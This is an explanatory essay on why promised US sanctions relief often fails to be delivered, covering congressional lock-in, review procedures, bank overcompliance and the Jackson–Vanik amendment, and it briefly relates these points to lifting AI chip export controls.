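# Why promised sanctions relief often fails to arrive, and what that means for lifting AI chip restrictions

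## What sanctions relief is and where it can fail

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, payments, investment or travel that a government, or a body such as the United Nations, places on a foreign state, company or person. They are usually meant to deter or change conduct that the government objects to, according to *Sanctions Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress (Collins-Chase, 2023). The state that imposes sanctions is the sender, and whoever they fall on is the target. Sanctions relief means easing or ending the restrictions. Senders often promise it in exchange for something specific, such as the closure of a nuclear plant or the signing of a peace agreement.

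Targets of sanctions often get less than the sender promised, partly because the word "relief" covers two things. Legal relief is the removal, suspension or waiver of a restriction in law. Delivered relief is the trade, payments and investment that the target gains as a result. A president can sometimes grant legal relief with a signature, but delivered relief also depends on banks, insurers, shippers and buyers, who decide for themselves whether to do business with the target. Relief is credible when the target has good reason to expect that the sender will grant legal relief, that business will follow, and that both will last if the target complies. Whether relief is credible is an old question in nuclear diplomacy, and it would arise again if a state accepted limits on its AI development in return for an end to US controls on AI chips.

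### The parts of a sanctions system

The United States uses economic and financial sanctions more than any other country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Economic Sanctions?* Its programmes typically begin with an executive order in which the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The declaration lets him use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block property and forbid transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*, the emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president renews it, and either a presidential proclamation or a joint resolution of Congress can end it sooner.

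Congress has also written some sanctions into statute, and the president can ease these only as far as the statute allows. If the statute gives him no power to ease a sanction, only Congress can end it, a situation called legislative lock-in.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers and enforces US sanctions. Its best-known tool is the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Under OFAC's definitions, blocking freezes property without seizing it. The owner keeps the title but cannot sell, move or spend the asset without permission. Any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more is also blocked, even if it is not on any list. OFAC publishes no "safe list" of permitted partners, so a foreign buyer has to trace the ownership of its counterparties itself. A different agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry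 and Security (BIS), administers export controls, including those on AI chips. It keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence.

Primary sanctions bind those under the sender's own jurisdiction. For the United States, that means its citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone on its territory, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Secondary sanctions threaten penalties against foreigners who deal with the target, even when no American takes part. The United States never had much trade with North Korea to cut off, so its primary sanctions there have had almost no practical effect. *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal* (2018), published by 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs, argues that US sanctions matter mainly because they influence North Korea's foreign partners.

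Dollar payments extend the reach of primary sanctions beyond America. When an Italian firm pays a foreign supplier in dollars, its bank typically sends the payment through a correspondent bank, which makes payments abroad on another bank's behalf. For dollars, the correspondent is usually in New York and is therefore a US person. Primary sanctions can thus apply to a sale between two foreigners at the moment of payment, even if the goods never enter the United States. A foreign bank that lost its New York correspondents would lose most of its dollar business, which largely explains why such banks are cautious.

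The UN Security Council imposes and lifts sanctions by resolution, which any of its five permanent members can veto. EU law allows votes by qualified majority, but the Atlantic Council's *Easing EU Sanctions on Iran* (2014) describes unanimity as the established practice for both imposing and lifting sanctions. One reluctant government can therefore delay relief that all the others want.

### The forms of relief

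*Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret, 2021) orders forms of sanctions relief from goodwill gestures and looser enforcement, through wider exemptions and suspension, to full termination. A sanctioned target also needs to know who must approve each form and who can reverse it.

| Form | What it does | Who grants it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permits certain transactions while the prohibition stays in force | The agency that runs the programme, such as OFAC | The same agency |
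| Waiver | Sets aside a statutory sanction for a limited time | The president or a department, within limits set by Congress | The same official, by not renewing it; Congress, by amending the statute |
| Suspension | Stops a measure from applying, often on conditions | The body that imposed the measure | That body, or a deadline written into its decision |
| Delisting | Takes a name off a list | The body that keeps the list | The same body, by listing the name again |
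| Termination | Ends the measure's legal basis | The president for executive orders, Congress for statutes, the Security Council or EU governments for theirs | The same authority, by a new decision |

A general licence authorises a whole class of transactions, and anyone who meets its published terms can use it without applying. A specific licence covers only the applicant. Governments can revoke licences quickly. In May 2018, the United States left the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It gave businesses 90 to 180 days to wind down most activities, but revoked licences to sell Iran civilian aircraft soon after announcing its withdrawal, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center.

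Terminating a sanctions statute is nearly final, since Congress would have to pass a new one to restore the sanctions. Terminating an executive order gives much less assurance, because the next president can sign another on the first day in office.

Sanctions relief can also include a procedure for ending it. Under the UN's arrangement for Iran, a formal complaint of non-performance started a 30-day clock, and the old sanctions returned unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A single veto could block that resolution. Britain, France and Germany started the clock on 28 August 2025 (Debevoise & Plimpton, *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

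One transaction may need several forms of relief at once. In 2025, OFAC issued General License 25 for Syria, and the State Department paired it with a 180-day waiver of secondary sanctions under the Caesar Act, a US statute on Syria. According to an account on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the waiver protected foreigners doing the kind of business the licence covered. Relief therefore required action by two departments, and foreign investors had to plan around a waiver that lasted half a year.

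### An oil sale from promise to payment

Suppose an oil-exporting state agrees to dismantle a weapons plant, and the United States agrees in return to let it sell oil abroad. Inspectors confirm that the plant is gone, and an Italian refinery orders a million barrels for $70 million, payable in dollars. For the exporter to benefit, the sale has to become lawful, the refinery has to find a ship, an insurer and a bank, and the arrangement has to last.

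The sale can fail at the outset because the restriction remains law. A statute might penalise foreign buyers of the exporter's oil and give the president no power to waive it, so he has to ask Congress for repeal. The National Interest's *Tenacious Sanctions* argues that lifting a sanction tends to look like a kindness to a disliked regime, which makes it a domestic liability whatever has changed abroad. If Congress does not vote, the refinery would still face secondary sanctions for buying the oil, so it cancels. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a US trade law of 1974, still applied to Russia eighteen years after Russia had met its terms.

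Executive agencies can also delay sanctions relief without action by Congress. Colombia's FARC guerrillas made peace with their government in 2016 but stayed on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations for five more years. Delisting was legally straightforward but complicated by the US government's internal procedures, according to interviews by Crisis Group (2023), a conflict-research organisation. About 1,500 former fighters had signed up to clear landmines they had planted, but they did not get the necessary certificates because the certifying agency feared that vetting them would count as support for terrorists.

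If Congress then repeals the law, buying the oil becomes legal, but the sale can still fail. The refinery's lawyers check who owns the port, the tanker and the exporter's bank, and are satisfied. But the refinery's own bank in Milan declines to transfer the payment. It would earn only a small fee, which it weighs against the cost of the checks, the size of US fines and the chance that its correspondent bank in New York will stop doing business with it.

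Overcompliance is refusing legal transactions for fear of sanctions or their enforcement. Crisis Group reports that many companies left Afghanistan after the Taliban took over, even though the United States had published general licences for extensive commercial dealings. Sanctions were not the companies' only worry. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, describes the market's usual response to new relief as "wait and see". Iran met the same problem from 2016, when the legal steps went to plan but the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described practical relief as "halting".

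Even after a payment is completed, the exporter may be unable to spend the money. The $70 million could reach an account in Europe, for example, and stay there because no bank will transfer it further. In 2014, according to 38 North, US officials had to work hard to get Iran access to a limited part of its own restricted oil revenue.

Suppose instead that the Milan bank agrees and the exporter is paid, but a year later a new US president restores the ban. The second tanker is already at sea when the refinery cancels its contract, and the New York bank must block any payment that reaches it. The exporter has sold one cargo and given up a plant that would take considerable time and money to rebuild.

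The prospect that relief will be withdrawn discourages trade long before any withdrawal, because the Milan bank makes its decision knowing that an election could bring sanctions back. A 2018 study published by Crisis Group found that compliance worries, combined with the fear of renewed US sanctions, were the main obstacle to multinational companies' trade and investment in Iran even before the United States left the agreement. Trade may therefore fail to start because nobody expects the relief to last, a problem that clearer guidance for banks would not fix.

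*The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, sorts the obstacles to effective relief into political, legal and economic ones. In the invented sale, the statute is a legal obstacle, the reluctance to repeal it is a political one, and the bank's calculation is an economic one. The new president then creates another political obstacle, so relief can still fail after the sender has removed the legal ones.

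### When the target has not complied

If inspectors find the target's weapons plant still running, the sender can keep its oil ban without breaking its promise. The trade figures would show no oil sold, just as they would if the target had complied and Congress had refused to lift the ban. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs a clear statement of what the target agreed to do and some way to check whether it did.

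Some cases are fairly clear. In October 2019 the United States sanctioned two Turkish ministries and several officials over an offensive in north-eastern Syria, and it lifted the sanctions once Turkey halted the assault. With Venezuela, negotiators appeared to have agreed which sanctions would be eased after which changes to how the 2024 election was run. Venezuela failed to make some of the changes, and the United States reinstated the sanctions, as Just Security recounts.

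North Korea is harder to classify because each government could point to the other's failure to keep the deal. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under the 1994 Agreed Framework, then secretly began to enrich uranium. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) accepts that this violated the spirit of the deal, but points out that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief.

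Relief sometimes arrives even when the target has not complied. The International Bar Association's *Russian sanctions* reports that from March to June 2026 the US Treasury allowed the sale of Russian crude oil already at sea, citing the need to steady oil prices. Russia had not ended its war in Ukraine. Targets that see this may reasonably conclude that relief depends more on the sender's needs than on their own behaviour.

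### Coercion, denial and the need for an exit

Richard Nephew, the lead US sanctions negotiator with Iran in 2013 and 2014, describes sanctions in his article *The Hard Part* (2018) as a psychological tool as much as an economic one. Their power depends on the sender's ability to impose and remove pain, and on the target's belief that accommodating the sender will end it. A target that decides almost nothing it does will satisfy the sender has little reason to concede and may as well learn to live with the sanctions. Nephew observes that relief was "controversial, complicated and halting" in cases from Cuba to Libya, and that the resentment this caused put some of the underlying agreements at risk. In March 2016, then US Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew urged that relief be credible once sanctions achieve their aims, and that the sender not change its demands (Atlantic Council, 2020).

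All this applies to coercion, where the sender wants the target to change its behavior. Under denial, the sender wants to leave the target with less money, fewer weapons or worse technology. A denial measure works for as long as it is in force, whether or not the target sees any prospect of relief. Crisis Group lists both restricting resources and changing the calculations of conflict parties among the purposes of US sanctions. It cites the measures against Russia, which US officials describe as a way to keep advanced technology from the Russian military.

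Achieving the goal of a denial measure can even strengthen the case for keeping it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy argued that with the old programme destroyed, there was more reason to enforce the sanctions on nuclear and missile procurement, though one could also argue that sanctions on the programme had lost their purpose.

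Many sanctions programmes aim at both changing conduct and denial, which weakens any offer of relief. According to Just Security, Russia regards Western sanctions as a long-term strategy of economic containment. A government that believes this will doubt that changing its conduct would end them. A sender that wants denial can still agree to lift sanctions, but in return it will want something that reduces the danger by about as much as the sanctions did, which is more than good behaviour. Controls on AI chips raise the same difficulty.

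A sender that sincerely wants to coerce still has to plan how it will lift the sanctions. Clingendael names four trade-offs: clarity against flexibility, coalition size against manageability, timing against leverage, and reversibility against credibility. Precise conditions tell the target what to do, but they limit the sender's options if circumstances change. A larger coalition applies more pressure but has more members to consult about lifting sanctions. On timing, 38 North's article, also by Nephew, favours small, concrete early steps, because North Korea would have little confidence in a reward due only after full disarmament.

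Reversibility is the most awkward of the four. Hudáková and colleagues count it in favour of easing sanctions, because a sender that can restore them need not lose its leverage. The bank in Milan would see the same power as a reason to stay away. For North Korea, Nephew proposed making the United States responsible for removing sanctions and North Korea responsible for the results. The agreement would list concrete acts for the United States to perform and would promise no rate of economic growth. That division is fair where investors stay away because of the target's own laws and business climate, but much less fair where they stay away because they fear the sender, since the target can do very little about that.

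## Sanctions laws that a president cannot lift alone

A US president can impose a sanction by signing an order, but he often cannot lift one alone. If a statute requires him to apply a sanction and gives him no way to ease it, ending the sanction takes a new law. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must vote to override his veto.

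The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA) makes it harder for a president to ease sanctions on Russia than to add them. Under a rule of construction in the U.S. Code, nothing in the act's title on Russia limits the president's emergency powers, with two exceptions. One is section 216, which lets Congress stop him from easing sanctions on Russia. He can still add new ones on his own.

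Many statutes limit a president's power to lift sanctions without removing it entirely. How much relief he can honestly promise a target depends on whether the law contains a waiver, what he must certify before using his powers, whether the sanction expires, and whether Congress can review his decision.

### What the clauses allow

Waivers differ in their terms. In 2022 Congress required sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in significant dealings in Russian gold. Under the U.S. Code, the president can waive them for a particular person if he finds this to be in the national interest and gives Congress his reasons. Other waivers expire after a fixed time, like the 180-day waiver under the Caesar Act. A refinery with a ten-year supply contract would need about twenty consecutive waivers of that length, each decided by whoever was president at the time.

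Certification clauses make relief depend on a finding about the target. The Helms–Burton Act of 1996, which wrote the US embargo on Cuba into statute, has some of the most demanding. Under *Termination of economic embargo of Cuba* and the sections that follow it in the U.S. Code, the president can suspend the embargo only after determining that a "transition government" holds power in Cuba. Such a government must have legalised all political activity, freed all political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised free elections within 18 months. It also must not include Fidel or Raúl Castro.

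To end the embargo for good, the president must make a further finding that Cuba has a democratically elected government. That government must also be moving towards a market economy and have made progress in returning property to US citizens. Once he makes the finding, the president has to terminate the embargo, and several of the underlying statutes lapse without another vote in Congress. The act therefore lets him end the embargo only after a new government has replaced the one under embargo. He could not offer the current government an end to the embargo in exchange for, say, the closure of a foreign intelligence base.

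A condition can also depend on a third country. Under a law Congress passed in 2024, Russian state assets frozen by the Treasury cannot be released until the president certifies that the fighting in Ukraine has ceased. A ceasefire alone would not be enough, because Russia must also have paid Ukraine full compensation or joined a genuine international mechanism that will settle the debt by agreement. The sum is modest. Congress put the assets reportedly under US jurisdiction at $4 billion to $5 billion, out of roughly $300 billion frozen worldwide.

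Whether a sanctions law has an expiry date determines which side has to win a vote in Congress. The Helms–Burton sections on ending the embargo have none, so the embargo continues if Congress does nothing. The gold sanctions of 2022 were due to end after three years at the latest, so their supporters had to pass an extension to keep them, though the president could keep existing sanctions on particular people past the deadline if he judged it to be in the national interest. Under the 2024 law on Russian assets, the president's power to confiscate the assets ends after five years at most, but the bar on returning them lasts until he makes the certification.

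Under congressional review, the president can still ease sanctions but has to wait. Section 216 of CAATSA, codified as *Congressional review of certain actions relating to sanctions* (2019), applies when he wants to terminate a Russia sanction or waive one for a particular person. It also covers any licence that significantly alters US policy towards Russia, but exempts routine licences. Without the licence provision, a president who could not end a sanction might license so much trade that little of the sanction remained.

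The procedure begins when the president sends Congress a report on what he proposes and why. He then has to wait 30 days, or 60 if he submits the report between 10 July and 7 September. In that time Congress can pass a joint resolution of approval or disapproval. If both houses pass a disapproval, he must wait another 12 days, and 10 more if he vetoes it. The process can therefore delay relief by up to 52 days, or 82 in summer. He may go ahead if Congress passes nothing, but not if a disapproval becomes law.

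Section 222 of CAATSA wrote earlier presidential orders on Russia sanctions into law. To terminate these sanctions for a given person, the president has to go through this review and also satisfy a certification clause by notifying Congress that the person has stopped the conduct behind the sanctions or is moving to stop it.

Two years earlier, Congress had created almost the same procedure for Iran in the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, passed that May, two months before negotiators concluded the JCPOA. The president had five days to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, legally binding or not, and could not grant new relief from statutory sanctions under it during the review. If Congress had disapproved the agreement, it would have remained in place, but the president would have lost the power to grant that relief. Iran would almost certainly have abandoned the deal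 without relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015).

The 2015 act also imposed conditions on relief after it had begun. Every 90 days the president had to determine whether he could certify that Iran was fully implementing the agreement, had corrected any material breach, and had done nothing that could significantly advance a weapons programme. He also had to certify that suspending the sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's steps and vital to US national security. Iran could keep every commitment and still lose the certification, because certification also depended on the president's view of American interests.

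If the president failed to certify, or found a material breach that Iran had not cured, party leaders in either house could introduce a bill to reinstate the sanctions. Congress had already written the bill, leaving a blank for the sanctions laws to be named. Senators could debate it for no more than ten hours, so opponents could not filibuster it and a simple majority could pass it. The act had no equivalent procedure for making the relief permanent.

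### The count in the Senate

Under a review law, opponents of a president's sanctions relief have to enact a disapproval, which he can veto. If all 100 senators vote, overriding the veto takes 67 of them and two thirds of the House, so 34 senators are enough to protect the relief. The president may not need the veto, because senators can usually keep debating a measure until 60 of them vote to stop. This lets 41 senators keep a disapproval from reaching a final vote.

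If a statute makes sanctions mandatory and has no usable waiver, the president needs Congress to repeal or amend it. The Senate's 60-vote rule now works against him, because 41 senators can block the bill indefinitely. He also needs a majority in the House.

| | Review law | Mandatory statute |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | Relief goes ahead | The sanction stays |
| Senators needed to secure relief | 34 to sustain a veto, or 41 to block the vote | 60, plus a House majority and the president's signature |
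| Senators needed to stop relief | 67, plus two thirds of the House | 41 |

Sanctions relief with 34 to 59 supporters in the Senate would survive a congressional review but fail to win repeal of the sanctions law. Support for deals with unpopular governments often falls in that range, as it did for the JCPOA.

By 8 September 2015, 42 senators supported the Iran agreement, one more than it needed to avoid a veto fight, according to the Jewish Journal (2015). Two days later, a motion to end debate on the resolution of disapproval received 58 votes to 42, two short of the 60 it needed, according to USIP. The last attempt failed on 17 September by 56 to 42, with two Republican opponents of the deal absent, the Lincoln Daily News (2015) reported. The review period then ran out, and President Obama kept his power to waive the sanctions.

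The House never voted on the disapproval, but it rejected a bill to approve the agreement by 269 to 162, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Daily Floor Review* (2015). That vote had no legal effect, because the 2015 act let relief proceed without approval. If the relief had needed Congress's approval, it would have lost heavily in the House and fallen 18 votes short in the Senate.

The Rusal case tested section 216 of CAATSA. OFAC had sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, along with its parent EN+ and the power company EuroSibEnergo. In December 2018 the Treasury announced that it would delist all three. Treanor's *Senate Rejects Resolution to Block the Lifting of Sanctions against Russian Companies* cites then Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's explanation that the companies were listed because Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned Russian businessman, had an ownership interest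 in them, not because of any illegal conduct of their own. Under that reasoning the companies could earn relief by reducing his stake, without any change in Russian policy.

Senate Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval. Senator Robert Menendez, who had helped write CAATSA, told colleagues they had until Thursday to block the delisting (Congressional Record, 2019). Section 216 allows no debate on whether to take up such a resolution, so that step needs only a simple majority, and on 15 January 2019 the Senate took it up by 57 votes to 42 (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 15, 2019*). But the section does not limit debate on the resolution itself. The next day a vote to end debate failed by the same count, three short of the 60 needed, even though 11 Republicans had joined the Democrats (Associated Press, 2019). OFAC lifted the sanctions later that month.

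In both years, a majority of the Senate voted against the relief, but it went ahead because 42 senators voted to protect it. All of them caucused with the president's party. Under a review law, a president therefore needs to keep the support of most of his own party, but he doesn't need the many votes from the other party that a repeal would have required.

These votes do not show how senators would have voted under different rules. Some may have felt freer to oppose the Iran relief because they expected it to survive. Rusal also had unusual support. The companies and some European governments lobbied for months, and Ireland's foreign minister hoped the outcome would protect jobs at Aughinish Alumina, a Rusal unit in his country, according to The Moscow Times' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska*. The defeat of the resolution also averted a likely jump in world aluminium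 prices, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Russia Sanctions Test in the U.S. Senate* (2019). A sanctioned state with little to sell could not expect similar support.

### Why legislators tie presidents' hands

In the 2015 Iran act, Congress argued that it should have a say in easing its sanctions because it had imposed them, and it credited them with bringing Iran to the negotiating table. Legislators also use votes on sanctions relief to press demands that negotiators left out of the deal. In September 2015 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, offered an amendment to bar relief until Iran released four prisoners and recognised Israel, according to Senate Democrats' *Cloture on Iran Nuclear Resolution of Disapproval Not Invoked*.

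Limits on what a government can concede can also help it in the negotiation itself. *Ending Economic Sanctions* (Dorussen and Mo, 2001) models the end of sanctions as part of a bargain between two states over a contested policy. Part of its argument rests on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. A government can use this to its advantage by committing itself to its preferred outcome in front of domestic groups that care about the dispute. It can then truthfully tell the other side that it cannot settle for less.

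Suppose a target has ten weapons plants and would close up to seven to be rid of sanctions, while the sender would accept as few as four. Any number from four to seven would leave both better off. If the sender has bound itself to demand seven, the target must either close seven or live with the sanctions, so it closes seven. But suppose the target's leader has also sworn at home to close no more than five. Then no number satisfies both commitments, and the sanctions continue even though both governments would privately prefer a deal. Dorussen and Mo likewise find that commitment strategies improve a state's bargaining position but make the conflict harder to resolve.

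They also consider rent-seeking, which here means that a government benefits politically from the sanctions. For example, an import ban may shelter a domestic producer, who supports the government in return. Lifting the ban would end that arrangement, so the government has a reason to keep the ban that has little to do with the target's conduct.

Dorussen and Mo tested these ideas with data on the duration and ending of sanctions begun between 1914 and 1990. They report clear evidence that commitment strategies affect how long sanctions last. This fits the suspicion that lock-in delays relief but falls well short of proving it, because sanctions can also last a long time when the target never complies, and a measure of duration does not separate those cases from broken promises. The data also end six years before Helms–Burton. The model describes a government that chooses its own constraints,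 whereas Congress often binds a president who does not want to be bound. Krustev and Morgan (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, go further, arguing that neither international bargaining nor domestic politics gives a fully satisfactory explanation of when sanctions end.

### Believable threats and believable promises

The best argument for mandatory penalties is that they make the threat of sanctions more credible. A government thinking of building a nuclear weapon may doubt that a president will punish it, since he might want its help on something else or prefer to avoid the cost to American exporters. It has less reason for doubt if the law requires him to act. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, makes this argument in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). He writes that the United States at first had no sustained record of imposing nonproliferation sanctions,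 and that its threats gained credibility once Congress began to mandate penalties in the 1970s. Academic studies have since found that the threat of sanctions helped deter the spread of nuclear weapons.

Legislators also worry that a president will give too much away. Supporters of the Rusal disapproval resolution thought it was too early to ease any sanctions while Russia's aggression in Ukraine continued. In 2026, the US Treasury cited oil prices when it permitted the sale of Russian crude already at sea, the kind of concession that worries legislators. If a president can trade away sanctions for a short-term gain of his own, the target has less reason to meet the terms that Congress set.

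The counterargument is that mandatory penalties that stop a president from going easy on an offender also stop him from rewarding one that reforms. Miller accepts the benefits of mandatory penalties but concludes that relief has become the weak point. Besides North Korea's delayed benefits, he cites three cases. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and remained under crippling sanctions. Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and eight years later a NATO air campaign overthrew its government. Iran was complying with the JCPOA when the United States left it.

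Miller's cases are good evidence that American assurances have lost value, but weaker evidence that mandatory statutes are the cause. The UN Security Council, where Congress has no vote, imposed the main sanctions on Iraq. No sanctions statute caused the air campaign in Libya. A president withdrew Iran's relief in 2018, using the discretion that defenders of flexible sanctions want presidents to have.

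Lock-in did contribute indirectly to the Iranian outcome. Because Congress had not repealed its sanctions, Obama could only offer Iran relief that left the statutes in place, and his successor did not need Congress to bring the sanctions back. The 2015 act states that "only Congress can permanently modify or eliminate that regime". A mandatory statute therefore tends to produce temporary relief if it has a waiver, and may produce none if it doesn't. Repeal would be more durable, though a president could still use his emergency powers to impose new sanctions.

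A law can make a penalty mandatory and still offer a credible way to end it. Helms–Burton requires the president to end the embargo once he has made the required finding, which would be a strong promise if the existing Cuban government could meet the conditions. A law could also impose a mandatory penalty for enriching uranium and end it automatically once inspectors confirmed that enrichment had stopped. Legislators would have to give up the option of adding demands later, which is valuable to them. The Jackson–Vanik amendment had a narrow condition, freedom to emigrate, but Congress still had to vote before Russia was fully released from it.

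Miller proposes letting Congress vote on a resolution of disapproval, as a middle way between free presidential discretion and Senate approval of a treaty. He hopes that consultation will win support from both parties and make later policies less likely to undercut the deal. The Iran vote supports only part of this argument. Congressional review let the relief begin, which a requirement for approval would have prevented, but it also put 58 senators and a majority of the House on record against the agreement. A target has good reason to worry about the next election if its relief survives with the support of only 42 senators.

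The same arithmetic applies to the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026, which would end all types of US sanctions on a schedule set by a final deal. President Trump can rescind executive orders, but Congress would have to remove or amend some sanctions that the law mandates, including those connected with Hamas and Hezbollah, according to Dawn's *Why undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy* (2026). Members of his own party had already criticised the interim deal sharply. The National Law Review advised companies that a later nuclear agreement may also have to go through the 2015 review. Trump could get relief through that review with the support of 34 senators, but would need 60 to repeal the mandatory sanctions.

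## The Jackson–Vanik amendment and its eighteen years after compliance

Russia met the terms of the Jackson–Vanik amendment in 1994, but Congress did not stop applying it to Russia until 2012. Russia paid normal US tariffs throughout that period, so the amendment withheld much less from it than the length of the delay suggests.

### What the amendment required and withheld

The amendment is section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974 and is named after Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. It applies to "nonmarket economy" countries, a term the act left undefined. In practice it covered communist countries that lacked normal US tariffs when the act became law on 3 January 1975, according to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005), a survey for Congress. The United States had withdrawn those tariffs from communist countries in 1951, and the amendment set a condition for restoring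 them.

Under the U.S. Code, a country fails the amendment's test if it denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate, charges more than a nominal tax on emigration or exit papers, or penalises people financially for wanting to leave. A country that fails cannot have normal tariffs, US government credits or guarantees, or a commercial agreement with the United States. Normal tariffs, long known as most-favoured-nation treatment, are the rates the United States charges nearly all its trading partners.

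The president can restore these benefits in two ways. If he finds that a country fully complies, he reports this to Congress and repeats the report by 30 June and 31 December each year. If it does not yet comply, he can waive the test for a year at a time, provided the waiver would promote free emigration and the country has given assurances about its future practice. These decisions take effect without a vote in Congress, though Congress can overturn most of them by joint resolution. The trade agreement that brings normal tariffs needs congressional approval.

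Only a new act of Congress could permanently release a country from the amendment, whether the country had a waiver or fully complied. Both kinds of country got the same tariffs, and the twice-yearly reports on a compliant country were due for as long as it received the benefits.

### From the exit tax to Moscow's refusal

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for the higher education the state had given them. The fee depended on how much education they had and how long ago they had received it, and it could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars. In practice it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States.

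Jackson and Vanik introduced their legislation in early October 1972. Later that month the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement promising the Soviet Union normal tariffs, which it could not grant without Congress. Pregelj reports that Moscow had stopped charging emigrants punitive fees by late 1972. The sponsors reintroduced the measure in 1973 anyway, because it required free emigration as well as an end to the fees.

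Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spent much of 1974 negotiating a compromise with Jackson, and in October the two exchanged letters about the emigration that Washington expected Moscow to allow. The Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974) contains the waiver that Jackson and two colleagues proposed that December. For 18 months, the president could set the emigration test aside if he had received assurances that a country's practices would "henceforth lead substantially" to free emigration.

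To get normal tariffs through the waiver, the Soviet Union therefore had to give the United States assurances about how it would treat its own citizens. Moscow considered this an intrusion into its domestic policy, and after the act became law in January 1975, it declined the tariffs and credits on those terms. Romania accepted the terms that year and Hungary did in 1978, though Romania gave up its normal tariffs in 1988 because it no longer wanted to be subject to the amendment's conditions.

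### Whether the amendment helped people leave

| Year | Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 14,300 |
| 1972 | 31,300 |
| 1973 | 34,800 |
| 1974 | 20,200 |
| 1975 | 13,209 |
| 1977 | 16,736 |
| 1979 | 51,320 |
| 1981 | 9,500 |
| 1985 | 1,140 |
| 1986 | 914 |
| 1987 | 8,155 |

The figures up to 1975 come from a US government paper in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder on Jewish emigration. They count visas for Israel and leave out young children, so they are not strictly comparable with the later figures. The later figures come from three articles by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service: *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* for 1977 and 1979, *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* for 1985 and 1986, and *8000 Plus Soviet Jews Emigrated in 1987 but Activists Discontented* for 1981 and 1987.

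The steepest rise in visas came between 1970 and 1972, before the amendment could have had much effect. This contradicts The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, which dates the mass movement to the years after the amendment passed. Monthly visas then fell from 4,300 in October 1973 to 1,500 in May 1974, more than seven months before the act took effect and too early for the law itself to have caused the drop. Moscow may have been reacting to the bill as it went through Congress, but the figures alone are not enough to establish this.

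From 1975 to 1990, the Soviet Union had neither a waiver nor a compliance finding, yet annual emigration rose above 51,000 and fell below 1,000. A penalty that stayed the same cannot by itself explain changes that large. Some observers argue that Moscow let more people leave when it wanted better relations with Washington, and the prospect of a waiver could have been one reason it wanted them. But emigration also rose in the late 1970s, when relations were getting worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* attributed the 1987 rise to glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness.

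American supporters of the Soviet Jewry movement gave the amendment much more credit. According to JTA, they argued that it was instrumental in the release of many tens of thousands of people because it made the US commitment to free emigration clear to Moscow. This claim is hard to refute, since nobody knows how many people would have left without the amendment. Even fewer might have left in the worst years.

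The exit tax is better evidence for the supporters. The Soviet Union dropped it within about three months of the bill's introduction, when it had a newly signed trade agreement to lose. The Forward reports that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership committee, held a closed session on the proposed amendment in March 1973. The threat of the amendment may therefore have achieved more than the amendment did once it was law. That would fit the research cited by Nicholas Miller, which found that threats of sanctions helped deter the spread of nuclear weapons.

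### What Russia still lacked after 1994

President George H. W. Bush granted the Soviet Union a waiver in December 1990, a year before it broke up. Russia received normal tariffs in June 1992, also under a waiver, and President Clinton found it fully compliant in September 1994. The finding did not change Russia's tariffs. Pregelj describes moving from a waiver to a finding of full compliance as symbolic approval of a country's emigration policy, though for several countries it was also a step towards permanent release from the amendment.

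Russia still lacked permanent normal trade status, so successive administrations had to report on its emigration policy about 36 times to keep U.S. tariffs on its goods at normal rates until late 2012. They met "virtually no congressional opposition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013).

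The reviews do not seem to have held back much trade. US imports from Russia rose from $6.8 billion in 2002 to $29.3 billion in 2012, mostly because oil and other raw materials became more expensive. US exports to Russia grew from $2.4 billion to $10.7 billion. Trade and investment remained small for two economies of that size, but American companies and officials largely blamed Russian regulation and structural problems. Some investors may still have stayed away because Russia's status was conditional, which would not show up in trade totals.

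The amendment had withheld more from the Soviet Union, which went without normal tariffs and US government credits for about fifteen years. Even then, US security restrictions also limited trade, and Soviet central planning tightly controlled imports and kept out foreign investment.

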